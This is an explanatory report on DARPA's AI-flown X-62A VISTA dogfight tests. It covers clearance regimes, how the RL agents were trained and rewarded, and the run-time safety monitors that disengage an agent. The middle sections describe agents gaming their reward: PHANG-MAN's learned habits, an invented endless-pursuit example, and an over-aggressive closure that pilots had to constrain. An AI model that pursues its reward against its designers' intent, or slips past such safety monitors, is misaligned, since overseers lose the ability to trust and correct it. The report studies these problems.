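# AI-piloted flights of the X-62A VISTA in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, and how they were cleared

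## The program, the aircraft and what it means to clear software for flight

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the arm of the U.S. Defense Department that funds high-risk technology. It began in 2019 with the aim of producing software that pilots would trust to fly a fighter in close combat. In December 2022 its agents, neural networks that learn to dogfight by trial and error in simulation, controlled a full-size jet for the first time, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) notes that a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong. The agents faced only simulated opponents that month. In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against a real F-16 piloted by a human.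 The Defense Department called this a first in a program update, which DefenseScoop covered in *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

The test team needed permission to let unproven software control one particular aircraft, within stated limits and with people aboard. This permission was narrower than certification for service, which the agents did not have or need.

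### Why a dogfight

Dogfights should be rare in future wars, as DARPA acknowledged in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the announcement that launched ACE. The agency chose dogfighting partly because new fighter pilots learn close-in maneuvering early, which lets instructors find out whether they can rely on them. A dogfight also has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that seeing the X-62A only as a machine that can dogfight "misses the point", since the lessons apply to any task for an autonomous system.

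DARPA envisions a pilot who commands several uncrewed aircraft from his own cockpit. In *ACE*, DARPA's description of the program, the human decides on the overall strategy, the targets and the weapons, while the software handles the details of maneuver. The program emphasizes trust because a pilot who has to watch every turn gains nothing from this division of labor.

"Trust" here means both pilots' willingness to rely on the agent and whether the agent deserves that reliance. ACE measured pilots' willingness directly. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flew test pilots in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their physiological responses while software did the fighting. Those responses can't establish whether the agent deserves reliance, which is the question in clearing it for flight. DARPA's stated aim of "calibrating" trust amounts to getting pilots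 to rely on the agent as much as it deserves.

The 2019 plan was to move from simulation to sub-scale aircraft and then to full-size ones, with the fights growing harder as pilots gained confidence. The program skipped the sub-scale stage. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA at the time, said that going straight to VISTA saved a year or more. But because the agents went directly from simulation to a full-size jet with a crew aboard, the jet's safeguards had to contain risks that might otherwise have been taken with a smaller, cheaper aircraft.

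### Who did what

DARPA set the problem and ran the program. In December 2022, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI flew different agents. Johns Hopkins had earlier built the simulated arena for the AlphaDogfight Trials, the 2020 tournament from which ACE's agents descend, according to its paper *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Search, an Air Force test pilot, reports in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a team from the Air Force's AI partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined in 2022 and had its own kind of network flying within six months, while other ACE training timelines could run to years.

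The Air Force Research Laboratory ran a separate program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), whose agents fight beyond visual range. The 12 flights of December 1–16, 2022, which the U.S. Air Force described in *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, belonged to both programs. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours under AI control in tests that same month, so the total probably includes the laboratory's agents as well as DARPA's.

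The aircraft belongs to the Test Pilot School, whose research division manages it. Calspan, a flight-research company, supplied the VISTA Simulation System (VSS), the computers that let experimental control laws move the aircraft's control surfaces. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works supplied the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), which hosts the agents and passes on their commands. It also supplied a model-following algorithm that makes the jet respond like another aircraft. So most of the teams that trained agents did not help build the system that could switch them off.

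### One aircraft, thirty years of bad control laws

The only X-62A began as an F-16D. The conversion added extra computers in an enlarged spine behind the cockpit, programmable displays and a center-mounted control stick that no other F-16 has, according to Vintage Aviation News's *Flight Test Files*. The jet first flew in that form on April 9, 1992, as the NF-16D, but a shortage of money soon grounded it until the following year. It then made 95 flights to test an engine nozzle that could change the direction of thrust, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. The Air Force took delivery in January 1995. FlightGlobal reported that the jet was at one point on its way to the storage center at Davis-Monthan in Arizona when the service diverted it to the Test Pilot School.

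Its purpose was to imitate other aircraft. VISTA stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, though official documents expand it in several slightly different ways. The computers calculate how another aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick, then move the F-16's control surfaces to produce that response. Students at the school could therefore fly an aircraft that handled badly without anyone having to build one. Gray told Casem (2021), in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*, that almost a thousand students and staff had practiced on "aircraft with dangerously poor flying qualities" in this way.

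Doing that for decades requires a way to disengage a bad control law before it causes damage. A Calspan brochure from the NF-16D years already lists an automatic safety monitoring system. A learned agent is new in many respects, but for such a system it is another source of commands that might be wrong.

The Air Force renamed the aircraft X-62A on June 14, 2021. The X designates aircraft used to test radical configurations. An upgrade then under way would replace the VSS entirely and add SACS, which was originally meant to support Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory program for low-cost uncrewed aircraft. The team finished the upgrade in 2022, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*.

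Work has continued since the ACE dogfights. In April 2026, an agent aboard the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept a live target. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives the month, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) gives the number of intercepts. DARPA (2026) announced in July that agents were flying ordinary F-16s fitted with a conversion kit under the VENOM program, again with pilots aboard.

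| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 | The NF-16D VISTA makes its first flight | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| May 2019 | DARPA announces ACE | DARPA |
| August 2020 | An agent beats an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator at the AlphaDogfight Trials | DARPA |
| June 2021 | The Air Force renames the aircraft X-62A | Casem |
| 2022 | The team completes the upgrade | Hatch and Kozaitis |
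| December 2022 | ACE and AACO agents fly the X-62A against simulated opponents | U.S. Air Force |
| September 2023 | An ACE agent flies against a crewed F-16 | DefenseScoop |
| May 2024 | Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rides in the X-62A under agent control | Hatch and Kozaitis |
| April 2026 | An agent uses live infrared data; the series totals 27 intercepts in eight flights | Lockheed Martin |
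| July 2026 | DARPA announces agent-flown VENOM F-16s | DARPA |

The Defense Department counts 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfight stage, which is hard to reconcile with the department's dates.

### How an agent learns, and what bounds it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward, without a programmer specifying how to win. A simulator gives the agent numbers for its own speed, height and attitude, and for the opponent's position. The agent's network turns those numbers into an action. Search explains that the actions in ACE were a pilot's stick, rudder and throttle inputs. The simulator calculates what the aircraft would do next, and a scoring rule gives points for good results and penalties for bad ones. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions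 more likely, and repeats the process over a very large number of fights.

Search also points out that the ACE agents received the opponent's data directly, so they did not have to find the opponent with radar or cameras. This made it possible to fly against a constructive opponent, which exists only in a computer, because the agent receives the same kind of data whether or not the opponent is a real aircraft.

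The flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude, angle of attack and load factor in which an aircraft is allowed to fly. Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if this angle gets too large. Load factor is lift divided by weight, *n* = *L*/*W*, and pilots express it in g. At 4 g, a pilot feels four times as heavy as normal.

Load factor governs how fast an aircraft can turn. In a level turn at speed *V*, the rate of turn is

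ω = *g*√(*n*² − 1) / *V*,

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 400 knots a 2 g turn swings the nose through about 4.7 degrees a second, and a 4 g turn through about 10.6. Reversing direction takes 38 seconds in the gentler turn and 17 in the harder one, which in a dogfight is most of the difference between chasing and being chased. Training that rewards getting behind the opponent therefore pushes an agent toward hard turns, and so toward the edge of the envelope.

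Run-time assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody has proven safe. A separate monitor checks the aircraft while the controller flies it, and overrides the controller when the aircraft is about to leave a safe region. If the test limit were 6 g, for example, and the agent commanded a turn that would reach 7 g, the monitor would act as the load approached 6 g, regardless of why the agent commanded the turn. On the X-62A, the override is a safety trip, which disengages the experimental controls and leaves the safety pilot flying.

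This scheme is attractive because engineers have to prove only the monitor and the fallback, both of which can be fairly simple, and not the agent. But it works only if the monitor measures the right quantity and acts early enough, and if whoever or whatever takes over can recover from the state in which the agent left the aircraft. A limit on g also does not prevent an agent from steering toward another aircraft while staying inside the envelope.

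### Three kinds of clearance

"Cleared to fly" can mean three different findings, and press accounts of the X-62A rarely distinguish them.

Department of the Air Force policy requires an airworthiness approval before first flight for every air system the department owns, operates or modifies. U.S. Air Force guidance ties that approval to a documented configuration, limits, intended use and accepted risks. For this purpose, the upgraded X-62A was a different aircraft from the NF-16D because it had new computers with authority over the control surfaces. According to *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process*, the approval affirms, among other things, that an appropriate authority has accepted the remaining risk to the crew and others.

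A test safety approval concerns what people propose to do with the aircraft. A board examines the hazards in the test plan and assigns a risk level before flight. In the nose-to-nose passes of September 2023, for example, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, as seems likely, they would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Such a pass could kill someone even if both aircraft were in perfect order, because the hazard comes from the geometry of the pass. Testers reduce it with measures such as minimum separations and a gradual build-up.

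Certification, as used here, is a finding that a design meets published criteria for routine service. An airliner's type certificate is the familiar example. The U.S. Air Force's nearest counterpart is the Military Type Certificate, whose criteria are published in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516. This certificate is one of the Air Force's two types of airworthiness approval. The other is the Military Flight Release, which replaced several older documents, including the experimental flight release. Although both are airworthiness approvals, the practical difference is large for an experimental aircraft, because a release can rely on restrictions, such as a safety pilot or a closed range, that a fleet in routine service may not have.

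### Why learned software is hard to certify

Conventional flight software begins with written requirements, such as "the autopilot shall not command a bank angle above 60 degrees." An engineer can identify the lines of code that enforce this rule and the tests that exercise those lines, and can look for code that does not correspond to any requirement. A reviewer who was not involved in writing the code can trace each requirement to its code and tests.

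A trained network breaks the chain between requirements and tests, though both can still exist. According to the Defense Department, the ACE team trained and tested agents for compliance with envelope protection, collision avoidance and combat training rules. But no identifiable part of the network contains the rule about bank angle. Any tendency the agent has to follow that rule is spread across the weights, as a by-product of the scoring. Retraining to fix one fault can shift weights throughout the network, so it may change behavior in fights that had nothing to do with the fault.

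Testing alone cannot fill the gap. If a fight is described by only 20 numbers, each with ten possible values, there are 10²⁰ situations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Conventional software can't be tested exhaustively either, but an engineer can read the code and reason about what happens between the tested points. That is much harder with a neural network. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, stresses that the AI was "non-deterministic", but this is perhaps the lesser problem. Even if a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, a reviewer may be unable to say what it will do with an input nobody has tried.

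Kohler also writes that machine learning had been "historically prohibited" in this role because of high risk and a lack of independent control. The Defense Department described the ACE work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. An unnamed AACO official, who had an interest in saying so, said the X-62A's safety trips let his team fly an agent, revise it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, with no airworthiness or safety problem. That pace is plausible only if the permission to fly rested mainly on the aircraft, its monitors and its crew, and the agent was a part that engineers could swap.

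## Training the agents and preparing them to leave the simulator

A safety trip disconnects the agent, so an agent that keeps causing trips produces little test data. The ACE teams therefore needed agents that could win a fight while staying well inside the limits the aircraft would enforce. The teams have published little about how they trained these agents. The best-documented dogfighting agent is an earlier one that Lockheed Martin entered in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials. It flew only in simulation, but its designers published its inputs, its reward equations and their explanation of why it lost the final.

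Eight teams spent just under a year building agents for the trials, which were simulated gun fights between two F-16s. According to the organizers' paper, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the simulator ran faster than real time and used JSBSim, an open-source flight dynamics model. Johns Hopkins also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. Scripted opponents used prepared responses to the state of the fight, such as slowing abruptly so that a pursuer would overshoot. The strongest, AlphaMav0, had learned by fighting copies of itself.

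### What the agent observed and commanded

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received its own altitude, attitude, speed and angle of attack, and the opponent's position and motion. The designers added quantities that a pilot would estimate by eye, such as the bearing to the opponent. They also included the change in many values over the previous ten steps. The simulator supplied all of this without sensor noise.

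The agent output four numbers, for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. These went to the F-16's flight control system, not straight to the control surfaces. According to Search, the F-16 is deliberately unstable and would not return to steady flight after a disturbance without constant correction by its flight computer. The agent's commands, like a pilot's stick movements, are in effect requests to that computer. An agent that moved the surfaces directly would be unlikely to succeed, according to Search.

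### The reward

The simulated gun had no bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a cone two degrees wide projecting from its opponent's nose, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500,

which gives 0.4 at 2,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 and 1.0 at 500. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

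This score alone is a poor training signal. An untrained agent almost never points its nose within a degree of another aircraft, so it earns no points to learn from. Points far in the future don't help much either, because training usually discounts later rewards. PHANG-MAN's training valued a point at 99 percent of a point one step earlier. At 50 steps a second, a point two seconds away is worth 37 percent of its full value, and a point a minute away is worth practically nothing.

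The designers therefore used reward shaping, which means paying for intermediate achievements that experts think lead to a win. They trained three separate networks, or policies, with different payments:

- The control-zone policy learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. One part of its reward paid 1 point per step for pointing at the opponent from directly behind, and charged about 1 point almost anywhere in front of it.
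- The aggressive shooter earned most for close shots: about 3.7 points per step at 1,200 feet, against 2.2 at 2,700.
- The conservative shooter earned about 3 points at either distance, so it had less reason to risk its position for a closer shot.

Neither shooter's reward depended on which side it attacked from, and both learned to fire head-on. All three policies were penalized for flying low. The penalty reached half its full strength at 1,300 feet, so it took effect before the agent reached the altitude floor.

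A fourth network, the selector, chose ten times a second which of these three policies should fly. The designers froze the policies before training it. The selector had its own penalty for low flight, because switching between policies that each avoided the ground could still take the aircraft too low. Testing an agent's parts separately to clear it for flight could miss this problem.

### Training opponents and choosing a winner

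The training method was soft actor-critic. One network, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, learns to predict the reward that will follow from them. The actor then shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly. In simplified form, training maximizes the sum over all steps of

E[*r* + α*H*],

where E is the average over many fights, *r* is the reward at a step, *H* measures how varied the actor's choices are and α sets how much variety is worth. The second term stops the agent from settling too early on the first tactic that works. One rented computer ran 21 simulated fights in parallel. A policy took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

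What an agent learns depends heavily on whom it fights. It can learn tricks that work only on scripted opponents if it meets no others, or forget how to beat other opponents if it fights only its current self. Johns Hopkins addressed this by saving frozen copies of earlier agents and favoring the more skilled ones as training opponents. Pope and colleagues took a similar approach with PHANG-MAN, which started against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of it and imitations of rival teams' agents. Besides self-play, PHANG-MAN had 30 opponents. It fought the harder ones more often, but no single opponent accounted for more than 11.7 percent of the fights.

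The team then chose among 13 versions, each of which fought 100 times against each of three test opponents. The version it entered, 9b, won 191 of its 300 fights and lost 57, a margin of 134. A later version had a margin of 126, and another, whose selector was rewarded only for gun positions, had a margin of 91. But the team had picked the test opponents because they resembled rivals' earlier agents, so the margin measured how well each version would have done in the previous round.

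### The 5–0 results

PHANG-MAN finished second, losing the final by 16 kills to 4 to an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company. Heron's agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, 5–0. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the course 5–0 in a separate match.

Five fights are few. A pilot who would win 45 percent of such fights in the long run would still lose five in a row about one time in 20. Two clean sweeps make luck a poor explanation, but the conditions of the contest suited the agents:

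- They knew the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude at every instant, even when a pilot would have lost sight of him. *AlphaDogfight Trials* itself lists this "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features. The organizers gave the pilot displays meant to match it, but he had to read them through a virtual-reality headset while flying.
- The gun scored as soon as the nose lined up, with no allowance for the time bullets take to arrive. Agents that corrected their aim 50 times a second could exploit brief alignments.
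- The losing conditions that Pope and colleagues list are gun damage and the altitude floor. Collision is not among them, so a head-on charge cost only the damage that the opponent inflicted on the way in.

Heron's agent won mostly with accurate head-on shots in the first passes. In the fifth fight, Banger survived those passes by maneuvering hard out of the plane of the turn, and the fight lasted longer, though he still lost. He may have been starting to learn how to counter the agent, but one fight isn't enough to tell.

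### When the agent earns the reward and misses the point

Pope and colleagues trace PHANG-MAN's defeat in the final partly to their own training choices. With normal health, simulated engagements often ended soon after the first shot, so the agent had few shots to learn from. The team therefore gave the aircraft ten times the normal health during training. It also left the opponent's health out of both the agent's inputs and its reward. In the tournament, where health was normal, PHANG-MAN tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to set up a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more shots than its opponent, but from farther away, so each did less damage. In many of the fights it lost, the opponent had almost no health left. The designers suspect that the agent had learned to prepare for another exchange, which rarely happened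 when health was normal.

As an invented example, suppose a trainer gives an agent 1 point for every second spent behind the opponent and 10 points for a kill, which ends the fight, and counts points equally whenever they are earned. An agent that immediately gets behind the opponent and shoots it down after 20 seconds earns 20 + 10 = 30 points. An agent that stays behind the opponent for the full 300 seconds and never fires earns 300, so training will favor it. Raising the kill bonus to 50 doesn't change this, because the quick kill still earns only 70. It works better to reward changes in position, with 1 point for getting behind the opponent and minus 1 for losing that position. The quick kill then earns 11 points and the 300-second pursuit earns 1.

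When an agent makes this kind of mistake in a simulator, the result is a lost tournament. Engineers have to find the mistake before a flight by watching what the agent does, because its score looks excellent despite the mistake.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

According to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*, Heron's program went into the X-62A after Shield AI bought the company in 2021. If so, it was almost certainly changed first, because the tournament agents relied on several conditions that do not hold in the air.

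One problem is that the simulator's model of the airplane may not match the real jet. JSBSim's F-16 is a good general model, but the X-62A is a single modified aircraft whose response also depends on the computers between the agent and the control surfaces. An agent trained for millions of fights on a model that rolls slightly faster than the real aircraft will time its reversals for the wrong roll rate. Teams can measure the aircraft and correct the model, and Johns Hopkins APL continued its tournament work on simulation and aircraft dynamics in ACE. Kohler also mentions a "digital test environment" that accompanied the modified jet.

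Delay is another problem. Against a live opponent, the agent acts on data that the opponent's aircraft measured and transmitted a moment earlier. If the opponent's bearing is changing by 10 degrees a second, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the aim off by one degree, which is the entire margin of the tournament's gun. Noise has a similar effect. At 1,000 feet, a position error of about 17 feet shifts the bearing by one degree. An agent trained only on perfect data may move the stick in response to each small fluctuation.

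Lockheed Martin's team ran into a small version of this problem on the ground when it moved PHANG-MAN to a different type of graphics processor. Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million, which the team suspected was due to rounding. Because each output changed the next input, 50 times a second, the differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. To fix this, the team trained with inputs cut to six decimal places and outputs cut to two.

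For the larger mismatches, Pope and colleagues proposed domain randomization as a next step. The trainer varies the simulator from fight to fight, perhaps changing the drag, the delay or the noise, so that the agent can't rely on any one version of the airplane. The agent then performs tolerably in all the versions, but less well in each than it could have. Neither Shield AI nor Search has given the delays or noise levels that the ACE agents trained with.

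Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a case study on the company's own blog, describes testing agents first in a purely digital environment, then with real aircraft hardware connected to the simulation, and then in supervised flight. The middle stage can expose timing and rounding faults that a pure simulation hides. It still depends on a model for the aerodynamics, and some differences appeared only in the air. In a statement quoted by The Debrief, Hefron, the ACE manager, said that the 2022 flights met no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI's engineers wrote that simulation and flight do not match one-to-one.

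### The rules that human pilots obey

Air Force pilots practice dogfights under written training rules. The edition in force when the agents first flew was the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), published on November 29, two days before the December flights began. It distinguishes two radio calls. "Terminate" stops one engagement when a limit is reached but nobody is in danger, such as when an aircraft drops below the minimum altitude or crosses an area boundary. "Knock it off" stops everyone, and any participant who sees danger can call it.

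| Rule | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude floor, X-62A fights | 10,000 ft | Shield AI |
| Minimum separation, X-62A fights | 1,000 ft | Shield AI |
| Altitude floor, AlphaDogfight simulator | 1,000 ft | Pope and colleagues |
| Steepest dive while maneuvering below 5,000 ft above ground | 45°, or 1° per 100 ft of height if that is less | U.S. Air Force |
| Distance from the airspace boundary at which controllers warn fighters | 3 nautical miles | U.S. Air Force |
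| Separation between crewed and remotely piloted aircraft in radio and visual contact | 1,000 ft | U.S. Air Force |

Shield AI doesn't say whether its 10,000 feet is measured from the ground or from sea level, a difference of about 2,300 feet at Edwards. It calls the floor and the separation "knock-it-off" criteria, which is stricter than the manual, where crossing such a limit without danger requires only a "terminate" call. The company may be using the term loosely. The rule for remotely piloted aircraft did not strictly apply to a jet with pilots aboard, but its number is the same. An older supplement for Pacific units, U.S. Air Force (1998), refers to a smaller limit, a 500-foot minimum attack range in air-to-air training.

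The 1,000-foot minimum separation would have ruled out the tactic that won the AlphaDogfight Trials. Heron's agent closed to less than 800 feet in its head-on attacks, and the tournament gun did the most damage between 500 and 1,000 feet. An agent trained on that score would have learned to fly closer than the new limit allowed.

Training can incorporate rules in several ways, but the agent needs inputs that let it work out how close it is to each limit. The tournament as described had a minimum altitude but no lateral boundaries, whereas the airspace over Edwards has them. An aircraft flying straight at the edge at 400 knots covers the controllers' three-mile warning distance in 27 seconds. A level turn away from the edge uses about 1.3 of those miles at 2 g and 0.6 at 4 g, so the agent has to start turning within about 15 seconds of the warning at 2 g and within about 22 seconds at 4 g.

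The trainer also has to decide how heavily to penalize a breach. If the agent loses 5 points for a breach and gains 10 for a kill, it scores higher on average by breaking the rule whenever doing so raises its chance of a kill by more than 50 percentage points. Ending the fight as a loss at the moment of the breach is harsher and usually works better, though training can still only make breaches rare, and can't rule them out. Shield AI realistically describes its aim as "near-zero safety violations". The Test Pilot School's commandant reported no violations in the actual flights.

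Some of the rules can't be reduced to numbers. Pilots must also call "knock it off" when "a dangerous situation is developing" or when someone has lost track of the fight. That can't be written as a distance or an angle without deciding in advance which situations are dangerous. Software can check the numerical rules, but the people in the cockpits and the control room have to judge the others.

### The agent that closed too fast

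The clearest public example of a pilot's judgment becoming a training constraint comes only from the blog of Shield AI, the agent's developer. In early test flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gun shot, which made the engagements difficult to fly against a live aircraft. They suggested a rule of thumb tying closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers built the constraint into training, and the company reports an immediate improvement in precision and safety at the next test events. It gives no figures for the rule or the improvement.

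Limiting an agent's closing speed in proportion to its distance from the target should give it more time to aim and far more room to stop. Without the limit, an agent that starts 3,000 feet behind its target and closes at a steady 300 feet per second reaches the 1,000-foot limit in 6.7 seconds, still at full speed. If its closing speed may never exceed a tenth of the distance per second, it can still start at 300 feet per second, but it must slow to 100 by the time it is 1,000 feet away. The approach then takes 11 seconds.

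The tournament agents had little reason to learn this. PHANG-MAN's control-zone policy earned nearly 1 point per step for closing at 500 feet per second from 5,000 feet behind, but only about 0.02 for doing so from 1,000 feet. The designers reduced the reward at short range to discourage overshooting, but the reduction did not penalize arriving too fast. A separate term discouraged getting too close. Whether Shield AI's agent had a similar reward is unknown.

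Pilots found the fault, which the readiness tests had not detected. Before a live flight, Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90 percent of the simulated fights it began with an advantage and to die in fewer than 10 percent of those it began at a disadvantage. It also measured how smoothly the agent handled the controls, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it fired. An agent can pass all of these tests and still approach in a way that alarms the person in the other aircraft.

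More simulation would not necessarily have found it either. As a rule of thumb, 30,000 fights without a violation give 95 percent confidence that violations occur in fewer than one fight in 10,000. Shield AI says its agents fight millions of simulated dogfights a day, so it could collect that evidence in under an hour. But the evidence would apply only to the simulator and the opponents in it, and only to violations that somebody has thought to define.

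### What is public about the agents that flew

Shield AI told The Aviationist for *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that the team refined up to 8 million neural network parameters per agent during a single four-week test window. That is the number of parameters engineers adjusted, which may differ from the total in the network. Each of PHANG-MAN's three policies had about a million parameters, by a rough count from its published dimensions. If the flown networks had about 8 million parameters, they were larger than PHANG-MAN's but still far smaller than a modern language model.

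Search gives the only named architecture, a liquid time-constant network flown by the team from the Air Force–MIT partnership. Small differential equations govern each unit in the network, and a unit's response speed changes with its input. Because the network has memory, its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. To repeat a result, a tester therefore has to reproduce the preceding seconds of the fight as well as the moment itself.

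Shield AI declined to tell The Aviationist more about the agents used on the X-62A, but it did describe its general method. Fighter pilots break a mission into tasks and set the objectives behind the reward, and engineers combine neural networks with conventional rules of thumb and decision trees. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of a given maneuver came from a trained network and how much from rules that a person wrote. The flown agents' full inputs, reward weights and training times are not public, and neither are the scores DARPA used to narrow three or four competing companies to one. Shield AI says it was the only AI company selected for the final phase.

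## How the aircraft limits what the agent can do

An agent's commands pass through several computers before any control surface on the X-62A's wing or tail moves. The last is the F-16's own computer, which can block commands from the others.

Published descriptions of this hardware come from two periods. *VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing for the Test Pilot School and Veridian, as Calspan was then called, describes the NF-16D two decades before its upgrade. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the upgraded aircraft, from flights in September 2024, a year after the ACE dogfight. A human pilot made the requests on those flights, but the commands went through SACS, the system that hosts the agents.

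### From request to control surface

On an F-16, the stick input for a harder turn is a request for load factor. A speaker at the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022) explained that the flight computer treats this input as a g command until the angle of attack reaches 15 degrees, then blends in a limit on angle of attack. Moving the stick sideways requests a roll rate. The ACE agents' stick, rudder and throttle outputs were therefore in effect requests for a load factor, a roll rate and an engine setting, along with some rudder.

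In the 2024 flights, the software under test requested a load factor and a roll rate. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate (how fast the nose rises) and passed the roll rate on unchanged. The software sent no throttle command, so these flights do not show how SACS handles one.

The conversion depends on speed. With the wings level, the simplified model that Singletary and colleagues used gives

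pitch rate = (*g*/*V*)(*n* − cos θ),

where *n* is the load factor and θ is the angle of the nose above the horizon. From level flight at 400 knots, a request for 4 g becomes a pitch rate of about 8.2 degrees a second. At 300 knots the same request needs 10.9. A conversion of this kind is only as good as the airspeed reading behind it.

The model-following algorithm and the VSS come next, and make the jet respond like the aircraft being imitated. The VSS can imitate aircraft such as the MQ-20 drone and the F-16 itself, according to the trade site Airforce Technology. In the 2001 design, the VSS moved the control surfaces by a calculated amount for each command, then measured the aircraft's response and adjusted. Thurling and Landers warned that the jet's own actuators, the hydraulic devices that move the surfaces, affect the time delay in any such imitation. For the upgraded aircraft, Singletary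 and colleagues refer only to "lower layers" that calculate the elevator, aileron and rudder deflections, so it is unclear how the algorithm and the VSS now divide the work.

The commands then reach the original F-16 flight control computer. In 2001 the VSS sent it five actuator commands, matching the aircraft's five main surfaces: the two halves of the horizontal tail, the rudder, and the two flaperons, which serve as both flaps and ailerons. A separate command went to the throttle in the rear cockpit. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) describes the VSS as having "essentially full-authority" over the surfaces and thrust. A bad command could therefore have its full effect, so the protection had to come from cutting the VSS off.

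The VSS ran in parallel with the normal F-16 control laws, which were always available as a fallback. The aircraft is unstable, so disconnecting the VSS with nothing to replace it would leave the jet uncontrolled. The 2001 diagram shows the pilot's disconnect and the automatic monitors both acting at the flight control computer. The upgrade seems to have kept this arrangement. After the upgraded jet's first flight on September 20, 2022, Calspan (2022) wrote that the new VSS operates alongside the original computer, and that either the safety pilot or the aircraft can disengage the VSS. SACS was added later, and Calspan expected to finish integrating it in November, only weeks before the first ACE flights.

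| Stage | What is known | Aircraft described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Load factor and roll rate, in the 2024 flights | Upgraded | Singletary and colleagues |
| Conversion | SACS turns load factor into pitch rate | Upgraded | Singletary and colleagues |
| Surface commands | The VSS sends five actuator commands to the F-16 computer | 2001 | Thurling and Landers |
| Throttle | A separate command goes to the rear throttle | 2001 | Thurling and Landers |
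| Disconnection | The safety pilot or the aircraft can disengage the VSS | Upgraded | Calspan |
| Load limits with the VSS engaged | +6.8 to −2.44 g | 2001 | Thurling and Landers |

### What happens in a safety trip

The safety-trip system is older than the computers it now guards against. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits, that the Air Force first proved it in the late 1990s and that the 2022 upgrade left its core unchanged. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) calls the automatic part the VISTA Integrity Monitor and describes it as "quad-redundant", meaning it has four parallel channels.

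The full list of limits is not public. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give examples of what the VSS may monitor. Their paper is an Air Force Research Laboratory hazard analysis of a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly formation in the X-62A or a Learjet. The examples fall into a few groups:

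- the deflection of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and how fast each is moving;
- angle of attack and sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side;
- vertical and sideways load factor;
- airspeed, roll angle, roll rate and yaw;
- structural limits on the surfaces.

Monitoring the control surfaces as well as the aircraft's motion gives earlier warning of a fault. If a fault drives the elevator toward its stop, the elevator moves before the load factor builds up, so a limit on the elevator's rate can trip before the load factor is high.

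From The Air Current's account and the older descriptions of the hardware, a trip runs roughly as follows:

1. A monitored value approaches its limit, for example because the agent has pulled too hard and the load factor is nearing 6.8 g.
2. The system disengages the experimental controls. The agent may go on sending commands, but they no longer reach the surfaces.
3. The aircraft stabilizes under the normal F-16 control laws. The Air Current does not say exactly what this involves. Most likely the flight computer brings the load back toward 1 g and stops the roll, as it would if a pilot centered the stick.
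4. The safety pilot takes control and decides what to do about the attitude, speed and height that the agent has left him with.

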